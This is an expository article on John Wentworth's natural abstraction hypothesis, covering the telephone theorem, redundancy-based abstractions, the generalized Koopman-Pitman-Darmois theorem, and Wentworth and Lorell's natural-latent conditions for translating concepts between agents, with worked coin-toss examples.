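# The natural abstraction hypothesis and natural latents

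## What the hypothesis claims and the terms needed to read it

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the physical world leads many different learners, including people and machines, to roughly the same high-level concepts, such as tree, gear or temperature. An abstraction here is a summary that discards most of a system's detail and keeps what a learner needs to make predictions. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in 2021. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

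An everyday argument for the hypothesis comes from how small children learn words. A child can learn the word "apple" after being shown an apple and told its name once or twice. Wentworth explains why this is puzzling in AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A one-megabyte picture has about eight million bits, so there are about 2^8,000,000 possible pictures of that size. A rule for "apple" has to sort every one of them into apple or not-apple, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of 2^8,000,000. (Wentworth rounded the inner exponent to a million, which doesn't affect the argument.) A labelled example typically rules out at best half of the remaining rules, so a learner who began with all of them would need about 2^8,000,000 examples, rather than the one or two a child needs. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) conclude that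 nearly all the work of narrowing down what a word could refer to is done before the child hears it.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only that something narrows the candidates, without identifying what. A commenter in the discussion under *Natural Latents: The Concepts* pointed out that a child who learns "dog" from five examples already has concepts for animals, heads and legs, and only has to attend to a few differences in size, fur and ears. By the commenter's own rough guess, working eyesight alone cuts the candidates to about 2^10,000, and the concepts already in place cut them to nearer 2^8. That seems right, but it doesn't explain where "head" and "leg" came from. The example is also limited as evidence about other kinds of minds. Children have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, so an inborn human bias could do the narrowing. Chan, Lang and Jenner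 (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, accordingly count similarity between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general. The hypothesis is the bolder explanation that the world itself does much of the narrowing.

### Three claims that can come apart

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, split the hypothesis into three claims.

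*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, meaning that it takes far fewer numbers to write down. "Far away" usually refers to distance in space, but it can also refer to distance in time. A gear consists of an enormous number of moving atoms, but only one number, its angle of rotation, matters to the rest of the gearbox. An electrical engineer can ignore the positions of the molecules in a resistor and use the rule that voltage equals current times resistance. Wentworth also gives the example of a sled on a slope. Billions of things might affect its speed, but in practice an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

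*Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and speech.

*Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures (kinds of learning system) learn and use approximately the same summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner explain the reasoning with the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. Noise swamps the effects of each hair's motion before they reach the mouse, so the mouse needs only the cat's position and direction, whose effects do reach it. Almost any other creature that has to act near a cat would need the same two facts, whatever its goal.

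Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical. A researcher could simulate a realistic system in fine detail, compute which information reaches its distant parts, count how many numbers are needed to represent that information, and check whether a person would recognise those quantities. He regards convergence as more mathematical. Ideally, there would be theorems about which learners acquire which concepts in which environments, and researchers would use experiments to work out what those theorems should be. But convergence is partly empirical too, because a theorem covers only the learners that satisfy its assumptions, and whether a particular brain or neural network satisfies them has to be measured.

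A gear shows how one claim can hold while another fails. Suppose that speed and temperature capture everything about the gear that matters at a distance, and that people have concepts for both. Abstractability and human-compatibility then hold for the gear. But suppose a learner tracks only a mixture of the two, equal to twice the speed in turns per second plus the temperature in kelvin. The mixture has a value of 320 for a gear at 10 turns per second and 300 kelvin, and also for a gear at 5 turns per second and 310 kelvin. It is as compact as either human concept, but nobody could recover the speed from it alone. If such learners were common, convergence would be false. Chan, Lang and Jenner use blends of this kind to show that the convergence claim assumes natural concepts form a roughly discrete set, which contains speed and temperature but not a continuous range of blends between them.

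Human-compatibility can also fail on its own, because machines might all converge on a concept that people lack. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and suggested that we may likewise lack some concept that a more capable machine would find obvious.

A missing concept does not count as a failure of the hypothesis. In the same discussion, Wentworth granted that a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator would have no concept of snow. He claims that two people who have an intuitive notion of snow will not have notions that are arbitrarily close and yet different, which is why one can work out what the other means from a few examples. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that someone who meets snow late in life learns the concept quickly. These allowances are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute, since its defenders can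 always attribute a missing concept to missing experience. The essay *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* states that visiting aliens should come to share our concepts only after they have looked around on Earth with senses that pick up some of the same data. Language models have mostly observed text that people wrote, which is a different environment from the physical one.

The range of learners covered by "a wide variety" is unsettled. Chan, Lang and Jenner give Wentworth's working answer as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". That description would cover evolved brains and also neural networks, which training shapes through many small adjustments. The hypothesis also has stronger and weaker versions. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), a survey of the early evidence, adopts John Maxwell's distinction between a *unique* and a *useful* abstraction hypothesis.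 In the unique version, there is one definitive concept for humans and AI systems to converge on. In the useful version, there is a limited stock of good concepts, and different learners draw on different parts of it. If two cultures divide the same subject into different concepts, that is a much bigger problem for the unique version than for the useful one.

These claims all concern which concepts learners share. How to describe those concepts mathematically is a separate question, and Chan, Lang and Jenner complain that people conflate the two. The hypothesis could be true even if the mathematical description turned out to be wrong. Wentworth proposes that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, meaning information that many parts of a system each carry. The most developed form of this proposal is the natural latent, a hidden variable that accounts for the dependence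 between the parts and that an observer could work out from any one of them.

The hypothesis has practical importance for AI alignment. Humans care about trees, cars and other humans, and hardly anyone has preferences about quantum states. To give an AI system a goal in human terms, its designers need something inside the system that corresponds to those terms. If the three claims hold, a person's concepts have counterparts inside any AI system of the right kind that has learned from the same world. Researchers could look for these counterparts, and the word "tree" in an instruction would correspond to something definite in the system. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that this would help even if human values were not natural in the required sense, because the system would still have simple representations of many other human concepts. If the claims fail, designers may have to work to make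 AI systems use human concepts at all.

### Identical predictions, different insides

An old reason to doubt convergence, which Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions about the world and have radically different internal structures. In Quine's best-known example, a traveller hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Translating the word as "rabbit" fits the occasion no better than translating it as "undetached rabbit part".

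Two models can make the same predictions even if only one includes a hidden variable. Suppose an assistant has two coins, A, which lands heads 90% of the time, and B, which lands heads 10% of the time. Out of sight, the assistant picks one at random, tosses it twice and reports the results. Alice's model includes a variable for which coin was picked. In Bob's model, which has no such variable, the first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the second matches it 82% of the time. Both models give two heads a probability of 41%, two tails 41%, and each mixed result 9%, so no record of such pairs, however long, could favour one model over the other. More tosses per round would not help either. Bob could still match Alice's predictions without a hidden coin by setting the probability of each result given all the earlier ones, though his tables would grow longer.

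Wentworth accepts this, and in the AXRP interview he describes a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts everything on the way out. Its behaviour could be optimal while its interior looked like noise, so good performance alone cannot produce convergence. He expects robustness to help produce it, because training and evolution should favour solutions that keep working when the data or the system's own parameters change slightly. This is an expectation about real learners and does not refute Quine's logical point. Wentworth and Lorell respond that, in practice, human language works at all, researchers find interpretable structure inside neural networks, and engineers can merge separate networks with some success, though they say none of this is a guarantee.

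Alice's hidden coin is a *latent variable*, or latent, which is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observed ones. The observed variables, or *observables*, are the two tosses, written X1 and X2. The usual example of a latent in statistics is intelligence, which psychologists infer from test scores. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* extends the word to ordinary objects. A toddler's observables are patches of light and pressures on the skin, and she infers a ball from them. The general concept of a ball is even further from anything she could see or hold.

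Statisticians have long been wary of such inferences. In a 1984 passage that appears in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), Brian Everitt criticised investigators who name a factor and then treat it as a thing in its own right. He regarded "verbal ability" as shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. A defender of natural abstractions can partly agree, because the hypothesis requires that some latents appear, under whatever name, in the models of many different learners, but not that latents be anything beyond the data.

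### Measuring uncertainty and agreement

Comparing Alice's latents with anyone else's requires measuring how much one variable reveals about another. The theory uses measures from information theory, which the two coins can illustrate.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty in a variable, measured in bits. The entropy of X is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of its outcomes. A toss of a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, while a toss of Coin A, which usually lands heads, has 0.47 bits. The first toss has 1 bit of entropy for Alice because she does not know which coin the assistant picked.

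*Conditional entropy*, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty left in Y once X is known. After Alice hears the first toss, the second has 0.68 bits left. If she learned which coin it was, 0.47 bits would remain. A conditional entropy of zero means that X determines Y, and a very small one means that it nearly does. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, the majority result of the first has a conditional entropy of only 0.058 bits. The result is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possibilities. In that range, the uncertainty is roughly one bit.

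*Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). The mutual information between the two tosses is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits. It is symmetric, so knowing the second toss reduces uncertainty about the first by the same amount. The mutual information between the hidden coin and a single toss is 0.53 bits.

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another: D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q). It is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the assistant tosses coin A and a forecaster takes it for a fair coin, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss. Unlike mutual information, KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is 0.74 bits per toss if the coin is fair and the forecaster takes it for coin A.

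A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about some unknown quantity. Suppose the assistant tosses the chosen coin ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences, but only the number of heads matters for identifying the coin. Eight heads, in any order, put the odds at 9⁶, or 531,441, to 1 in favour of coin A. The count has only eleven possible values, and no smaller summary would be sufficient, because each count gives different odds. Abstractability is in effect the conjecture that the world is full of summaries like this one, which keep information about distant events rather than about an unknown coin.

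A *Bayes net* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Wentworth and Lorell read each diagram as an equation which splits a joint probability into factors, one for each variable, given the variables whose arrows point to it. For Alice's model, with an arrow from the coin to each toss, the equation is

P(coin, X1, X2) = P(coin) × P(X1|coin) × P(X2|coin).

The probability of coin A and two heads is thus 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The equation holds exactly when the tosses are independent once the coin is known. It also holds when all three variables are independent of one another, so it doesn't imply that every arrow is necessary.

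A diagram can also be only approximately true, with an error equal to the KL divergence between the actual distribution and the product of the diagram's factors. If we remove the coin and draw the two tosses with no arrow between them, the equation becomes P(X1, X2) = P(X1) × P(X2), which gives two heads a probability of 25% instead of the actual 41%. The error is 0.32 bits. This equals the mutual information between the tosses, because mutual information is the KL divergence between a joint distribution and the product of the variables' individual distributions.

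## Theorems about information that survives at a distance

Wentworth's first mathematical account of abstraction defines an abstraction of a system as the information about it that is still relevant to variables far away. He offers this as a description of what people already do when they summarise part of the world. For example, someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles needs to know roughly when she will leave San Francisco and on which highway. The side streets she takes to the highway don't affect the Los Angeles end of the trip.

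Wentworth measures distance by the number of layers an influence must pass through. Physical influences are local, so a hot toaster can affect a thermometer across the kitchen only through what lies between them. The air around the toaster can be divided into nested shells. Given the full state of one shell, what lies inside it provides no further information about what lies outside. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates others in this way a *Markov blanket*. If M0 is the state of the toaster, M1 the state of the innermost shell, M2 the state of the next, and so on, these variables form a *Markov chain*, in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The layers can also be moments in time, with M0 as the state of a box of gas now and M1 as its state a second later.

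### The telephone theorem

The main result about such chains is the telephone theorem, which Wentworth named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. He gave a proof sketch, and Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* supplied a full proof. In their version, every Markov chain M0 → M1 → M2 → … has a sequence of functions f1, f2, … with two properties:

- fn(Mn) keeps everything that Mn reveals about M0, so P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | fn(Mn)).
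- As n grows, fn(Mn) settles down to a limit.

The first property is easy to satisfy. Let fn(Mn) be the probability distribution over M0 given Mn. This is a minimal sufficient statistic because any other sufficient statistic determines it.

The second property follows from the behaviour of mutual information. The mutual information between M0 and Mn cannot rise as n increases, because everything that Mn+1 carries about M0 has come through Mn. It cannot fall below zero either, so if it starts out finite it must approach some limit. Far enough along the chain, any two layers therefore carry almost the same amount of information about M0. If Mm is the later of the two and Mn the earlier, the difference is

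I(M0; Mn) − I(M0; Mm) = I(M0; Mn | Mm).

The right-hand side is the information about M0 that the earlier layer, Mn, would add for an observer who had already seen the later one, Mm. When it is close to zero, the observer would give nearly the same probabilities for M0 after seeing Mm alone as after seeing both layers. Seeing both is no better than seeing Mn alone, because Mm gets all its information about M0 through Mn. So fn(Mn) and fm(Mm) are nearly equal. A quantity that hardly changes from one distant layer to the next, such as the total energy in a sealed box of gas, therefore carries whatever information about the start remains far along the chain.

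In a comment on an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth states formally that this quantity is conserved with probability 1 in the limit. Chan, Lang and Jenner had to specify what that means. They assume that each variable is either discrete or has a probability density, and prove that fn(Mn) *converges in probability*, meaning that the chance that it differs from its limit by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero.

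Summarizing the theorem as "only exactly conserved quantities survive" would wrongly rule out an example of Wentworth's. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then throws the original away. In each later round, she cuts two new pieces to match each existing piece and throws the old ones away, making a small independent error with every cut. Over time, the average length in one round gets closer to the average in the next, but the two are almost never exactly equal. The averages still preserve a measurement of the original string forever, with an error no bigger than the typical error of a single cut.

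The theorem also places no limit on the size of the summary. If every layer were a perfect copy of the one before, the theorem would hold and all the information would survive. The theorem therefore does not establish abstractability, the claim that the information that survives at a distance is much lower-dimensional than the system it comes from.

### Why a limit says little about finite distances

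A chain with four states, in two blocks of two, shows what the theorem leaves out. At each step, the chain stays in its current block with probability 0.999 or switches to the other with probability 0.001, then lands on either state of the chosen block with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the initial state has 2 bits of entropy, one for the block and one for the position within it.

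The first step destroys the information about position, but information about the block fades slowly. After n steps, the chain is in its starting block with probability (1 + 0.998ⁿ)/2, which is 99% after 10 steps and 91% after 100. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between the initial and current states for this chain and for one that never switches blocks.

| Steps | Switches with probability 0.001 | Never switches |
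|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

To predict ten steps ahead in either chain, one should track the block and ignore the position within it. A theory of abstraction ought to pick out this kind of summary. But the telephone theorem concerns only the bottom row of the table, where the two chains differ completely. It holds trivially for the first chain, because an observer far down the chain assigns equal probability to all four starting states whatever she sees. Checking whether neighbouring layers carry nearly the same information would not help either, because the first chain loses less than 0.01 bits at each step after the first and still loses everything in the end.

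Chan, Lang and Jenner suspect that most interesting abstractions behave like the block in the first chain. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases it long before it could matter in another galaxy. They ask whether real systems have clearly separate levels of abstraction or whether information fades gradually with distance. The four-state chain has separate levels, since one bit vanishes immediately and the other lasts for hundreds of steps. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a gap in a gear or a toaster. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and said finite approximations had become one of his main concerns.

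### Redundant information and resampling

Another problem is that the summary depends on how one draws the layers. Shells around a toaster might transmit different facts than successive moments in time do, so a single system could have a different abstraction for each way of dividing it.

Wentworth tried to remove this dependence in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. He starts by observing that people can learn a good abstraction from many places. For example, they can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal, then use that speed to predict the average motion of every other patch. The speed is *redundant* information, but the velocity of a single atom is not, because no distant patch reveals it.

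He defines redundancy by *resampling*, which starts with values for a set of variables X1, …, Xn. Each step replaces the value of one variable, chosen at random, with a new one drawn from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. The redundant information is whatever information about the initial values remains in the final ones after many steps.

The simplest case has two variables, a fair coin toss and a written record of the result. If the record is always right, the procedure preserves the result forever, because whichever variable is discarded, the other determines its new value. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redrawn value has a 10% chance of differing from the other variable. Redrawing the two variables alternately leaves only about 0.01 bits of information about the original pair after ten redraws.

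Statisticians use nearly the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the influence of the starting values to disappear quickly, and it does eventually disappear in any finite system where every combination of values is possible. Taken literally, then, the definition implies that such systems contain no redundant information. Wentworth avoids this by considering infinitely many variables, but the result then depends on whether the number of variables or the number of redraws goes to infinity first.

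Wentworth illustrates the problem with 10,000 measurements of a stick, each with a typical error of 1 cm, and no other information about its length. Each round of the procedure redraws the length given the measurements, then redraws all the measurements given the length. The average measurement typically moves about 0.014 cm per round. After 100 rounds it has moved about 0.14 cm, so the original length is still easy to estimate. After a million rounds it has moved about 14 cm. The length is therefore redundant in practice only if the procedure stops early enough. He wrote that he was ignoring such subtleties and "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

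Counting information as redundant when it is present in only two places is also a problem. If every variable had one exact duplicate, redrawing one variable at a time would preserve everything, including details with no wider relevance. Chan, Lang and Jenner say that one would have to redraw several variables at once, but nobody has given a principled rule for how many.

The approach is attractive because it connects to the telephone theorem. If a quantity reaches distant layers intact, an observer can calculate it from any one of those layers. Resampling a variable in one layer doesn't change the other layers, which still determine the quantity, so the new value must be consistent with it. Resampling should therefore preserve the quantities that survive at a distance, however the layers are chosen, and a single body of redundant information would contain them all.

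This argument is less well established than the telephone theorem. Wentworth's version relies on an earlier claim that if the variables originally interact only with their neighbours, they should still do so given the outcome of the resampling. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that he later told them his proof sketch was incorrect and the claim might be false. They sketch a more direct argument that redundant information contains the far-away summaries, but they did not formalise it and are not certain it can be proved.

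### When a fixed-size summary exists

Even with a small summary, the remaining detail can be unmanageable. Suppose a chair consists of 100 patches of wood, each with ten possible states. A table of probabilities for all their combinations would have 10^100 entries, and knowing the right summary of the chair would not by itself shorten the table. Wentworth hoped to replace such tables with compact formulas by using the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, named after the three people who discovered it independently in the 1930s.

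The classical theorem is about estimating an unknown parameter Θ from independent samples X1, …, Xn of the same distribution. Normally, keeping all the relevant information means keeping more and more numbers as the samples accumulate. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, however, two numbers are enough for any quantity of data: the sample mean and the sample variance. According to the theorem, under certain regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to an *exponential family*, meaning that it has the form

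P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) × exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(Xi)) × Π h(Xi).

Here f and g are fixed-length lists of functions, h is a positive function, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The data affect the estimate of Θ only through the summary, Σ g(Xi). For a coin with an unknown probability p of heads, g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and f is ln(p/(1 − p)). The summary is then the number of heads.

This form follows from independence. The probability of independent samples is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per sample, and each term is a function of Θ. For D numbers to determine the sum regardless of the number of samples, every term must be a weighted combination of the same D functions of Θ, plus a part that does not depend on Θ. These functions make up f, and the weights make up g.

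The theorem fails without its regularity conditions. One of them, which *KPD is a weak obstruction* includes in its account of the theorem, is that the range of possible values must not vary with the parameter. If the samples are drawn uniformly between 0 and Θ, the largest one is a complete summary of fixed size, yet these distributions are not an exponential family. The theorem must also restrict how the summary can encode the data. A commenter on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth's extension of the theorem, pointed out that a list of real numbers can be packed into one real number without losing anything, more or less by interleaving their decimal digits. Without such a restriction, a summary of "dimension one" would always exist, and the theorem would be false. Wentworth acknowledges in *The Additive Summary Equation*, which supplies part of the proof, that the functions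 involved have to meet some mild assumptions for the idea of a summary to mean anything.

Exponential families are a narrow class. Cook (2020) recounts in *Sufficient statistic paradox* that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw a paradox here, because useful sufficient statistics exist only for this class while modern statistics works with far richer classes. If the world is full of compact summaries, it seems that either most of the world follows exponential families or the theorem's assumption of independent samples excludes most of the cases that matter.

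### Extending the theorem to dependent variables

The parts of a physical object are not independent samples, since neighbouring patches of a chair push and pull on each other. Wentworth's generalization replaces independence with *sparse* dependence, in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. The variables form a Bayes net once Θ is given, and they need not all follow the same distribution. If a summary of dimension D captures everything in the data about Θ, the joint distribution must have the form

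P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) × exp(f(Θ) · Σ gi(Xi, parents of Xi)) × Π P(Xi | parents of Xi, θ0) × Π P(Xj | parents of Xj, Θ).

The sum and the first product run over most of the variables, and θ0 is a fixed reference value of the parameter. For these variables, Θ enters only through the exponential. The last product runs over the exceptions, which can depend on Θ in any way. Exceptions have to be possible because a summary of D numbers could record D of the variables in full.

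The theorem is useful because it limits the number of exceptions. If the variables are independent given Θ, there are at most D exceptions. In a Bayes net, exceptions come in neighbourhoods, and if no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, they number fewer than k²D. Wentworth's example is a circuit of simple logic gates, for which k is 6. With a ten-dimensional summary and a million variables, fewer than 360 could be exceptions, and all the others would have to fit the exponential form. But if one variable interacts directly with most of the system, its neighbourhood may include nearly everything, so the theorem may rule out almost nothing.

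Much of the proof follows the classical one. Wentworth takes the posterior distribution over Θ as the minimal summary and converts it to log-odds against θ0. Because of the Bayes net's structure, these log-odds can be written as a sum in which each term involves only a few variables. A separate result about such sums shows that, apart from at most D variables and the terms around them, the summary must combine the terms by addition. When the samples are independent and identically distributed, any two variables can swap places, and he uses this symmetry to eliminate the exceptions. This version needs only a finite number of samples, as long as there are more than D.

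Conversely, for independent variables, any distribution of the required form has a sufficient statistic. Its dimension may be as high as 2D, because it may have to include the exceptions separately, but the extra dimensions hardly matter in a large system.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also formalised this theorem, with a prior distribution over the parameters and continuous variables, and extended it to undirected networks. They say that some of the regularity conditions still need clarifying. Their version describes the distribution on the assumption that a low-dimensional summary exists, and provides no evidence that one does.

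The later essay *KPD is a weak obstruction* avoids the paradox differently, by replacing independence with the assumption that the order of the data makes no difference to the inference. This allows summaries built from sums of powers of the data, in models outside the exponential family. It does not contradict Wentworth's theorem, which requires sparse dependence, because variables that all play the same role and are not independent are each linked to all the rest. An exact summary based on symmetry alone takes about as many numbers as the data. The essay shortens it by assuming that only the first few powers matter.

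The bigger problem for the theory of abstraction was connecting the generalized theorem to redundancy. The theorem is about estimating a parameter, whereas an abstraction is supposed to relate one part of a system to another. Wentworth planned to use the redundant information as the parameter. This requires the redundant information to be low-dimensional, which nobody had shown, and the rest of the system to remain sparse given that information, which is the locality claim whose proof had failed. By the 2023 review, Wentworth put the chance that the hoped-for result was false at 80%.

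### What the theorems do not define

Chan, Lang and Jenner conclude that these results do not yet define an abstraction. Resampling yields all of a system's redundant information at once. For a gear, that would include both its speed and its temperature. Nothing in the result would identify these as two separate concepts, or favor them over the blends of speed and temperature that the convergence claim has to exclude. A theory of concepts has to explain how to divide the redundant information into individual concepts, and none of the theorems does this.

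The results also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are equally likely to be both near +1 or both near −1, each with a little independent noise. If we describe the system by the two positions, it has redundant information, because either position reveals which side the pair is on. If we instead use the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles, the information is no longer redundant, because only the centre of mass reveals the side. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physics gives us reason to prefer some variables over others, since interactions are local and it makes no sense to mix the states of distant regions. One of the reviewers was not persuaded, because it seems perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their positions relative to it.

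Wentworth's opening example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* has the same weakness. He observes that many pencils carry information about pencils in general, so seeing a few reveals what the next is made of. A commenter objected that this treats each pencil as a variable from the start, though a pencil is already a high-level object. The theory would need a way to identify pencils among patches of matter before it could be used to find what they have in common.

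Even with the right variables, shared information may not be usable. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version has the maximum possible mutual information with the original, so the two are equivalent by the measures in these theorems. Yet a learner with one version could not use the concepts of a learner with the other. Convergence would help AI designers little if the shared concepts were scrambled this way.

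The sharpest disagreement was over abstractability. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called the claim "basically proven", provided that his proofs held up, but noted that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the claim's whole content is that the summary is low-dimensional. They are right, as the example of perfect copying shows, and Wentworth conceded in reply that he had made too strong a claim. Physical examples had led him to assume that there would be few conserved quantities. These theorems give even less support to the other two parts of the hypothesis, because they describe probability distributions and do not include learners.

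In May 2023, two months after the review, Wentworth wrote in *The Lightcone Theorem* that the telephone theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, and he proposed a replacement. He and Lorell later turned to natural latents, asking when one agent can be sure of translating its latent variables into another's.

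## Natural latents and the conditions for translating concepts between agents

The theorems about distance describe which information survives, regardless of who might use it. In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell instead consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain them with different latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latents determine hers, meaning that anyone who knew the values of his latents could in principle work out the values of hers. Her concept would then have a counterpart in his model, even if he had no name for it.

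Their answer is a pair of conditions that Alice can check in her own model, without looking inside Bob's. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents this as the theory's main attraction. People can examine their own concepts more easily than a neural network's, and the conditions would let them infer things about the network's model from facts about their own.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob both predict at least two observables, X1 and X2, which could be two photographs of a room or the states of a machine at two times. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents assign the same joint probabilities to X1 and X2 and agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2. They also assume that each agent's latent explains all the dependence between the two observables.

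A latent Λ that explains all the dependence satisfies *mediation*, meaning that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The error in this condition is a KL divergence, as for any Bayes net. With two observables, it equals the mutual information that Λ leaves unexplained:

ε_med = I(X1; X2 | Λ).

The other condition, *redundancy*, requires each observable to determine the latent on its own. A latent that meets this condition is called a *redund*. In the approximate version, the conditional entropies H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) must each be at most a small number, ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike, which a viewer could work out from any small patch of a picture of the bike.

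A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The 2026 post *approximate natural latents have exact prices* gives the example of two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. The room's contents are meant to be the natural latent, because either person can identify them from their own feed, and they account for all the agreement between the feeds. According to the post, one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent, so in practice the theory depends on approximate natural latents.

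Whether a latent is natural also depends on the observables. In the earlier example, the hidden coin mediates exactly between two tosses, but one toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin the assistant picked. If X1 and X2 are instead batches of ten tosses, either batch leaves only about 0.003 bits, so the hidden coin is very nearly a natural latent.

### Why a mediator determines every redund

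The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is a redund over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) illustrates this with two separated chunks of gas. The temperature and pressure together mediate between the chunks. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is a redund, because measuring either chunk would settle it. As the theorem requires, the temperature and pressure determine the answer. A mediator must include everything the chunks share and can also include irrelevant extras, such as the result of a die roll, whereas a redund contains only shared information and may omit some of it.

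The exact case has a short proof. Λ′ can be computed from X1 alone or from X2 alone. Given Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so the two computed values are also independent, yet they always agree. If, given Λ, there were a 70% chance that the gas was hotter than 50°C and a 30% chance that it was not, two independent values would disagree about this 42% of the time. Since they never disagree, Λ must fully determine Λ′.

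The approximate proof follows the same steps and adds up the errors. Begin with the diagram in which Λ points to X1 and X2, which has error ε_med. Attach a copy of Λ′ to X1. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this adds at most H(Λ′|X1) to the error, because that is all the uncertainty about Λ′ that X1 leaves. Attaching a second copy to X2 adds at most H(Λ′|X2). Now remove X1 and X2, which cannot increase the error. The remaining diagram has Λ between two copies of Λ′, and its error is exactly H(Λ′|Λ). Therefore

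H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Their worked example uses the earlier coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so ε_med is zero. The majority result of the first batch is an approximate redund, with an error of 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the majority result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

This bound is looser than necessary. The first batch determines its own majority result exactly, so only the second batch contributes to the bound, which falls to 0.058 bits. For someone who knows the bias, the actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

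### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is a redund, so every other mediator determines it and contains at least as much information. This makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redund, which makes it the largest redund. For most distributions, the smallest mediator and the largest redund differ, which *two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) describes as a sandwich with a gap in the middle. A natural latent exists only when the two are equivalent, so that there is no gap.

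Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, exactly or to within the error bound. They can differ only in how they label the same information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

This partly solves the problem of blended concepts. Suppose any patch of a gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature, and together these explain everything the patches share. The pair is then a natural latent. The blend discussed earlier is a redund but not a mediator, because someone who knew only the blend could still learn about one patch's speed by measuring another's. So the conditions exclude a learner who tracks only the blend.

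But they allow a learner to track the blend and the temperature. That pair can be calculated from speed and temperature, and vice versa, so it is an equally good natural latent. The theorem determines the total information in a natural latent, but not how that information divides into separate concepts. The earlier results on redundant information had the same weakness.

The uniqueness result is stronger than in previous versions of the theory. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell required only that one could drop any single observable without losing information about the latent, which allowed a latent to include random noise. For a long series of coin tosses, the 2023 post lists two natural latents of this kind: the bias plus an unrelated die roll, and the bias plus the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day. Both contain the same information about the tosses, but neither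 determines the other. The September definition excludes both, since no batch of tosses reveals the die roll or the rainfall.

The stronger definition also removes an awkward assumption. Alice's model does not include Bob's latent, and his does not include hers, so neither model gives joint probabilities for the two latents. In March, Wentworth and Lorell had to assume that the latents were independent given the observables. The September bound uses only how each latent relates to the observables, and it holds however one combines the models.

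### The translation theorem

Alice's latent is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. Given the assumptions above, every mediator Λ_B that Bob could use determines Λ_A if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows directly from the central theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is a redund. The argument does not use the fact that Alice's latent also mediates, so any redund in her model would translate, even a constant, which every latent determines but which carries no information. Requiring Alice's latent to mediate rules out such trivial translations.

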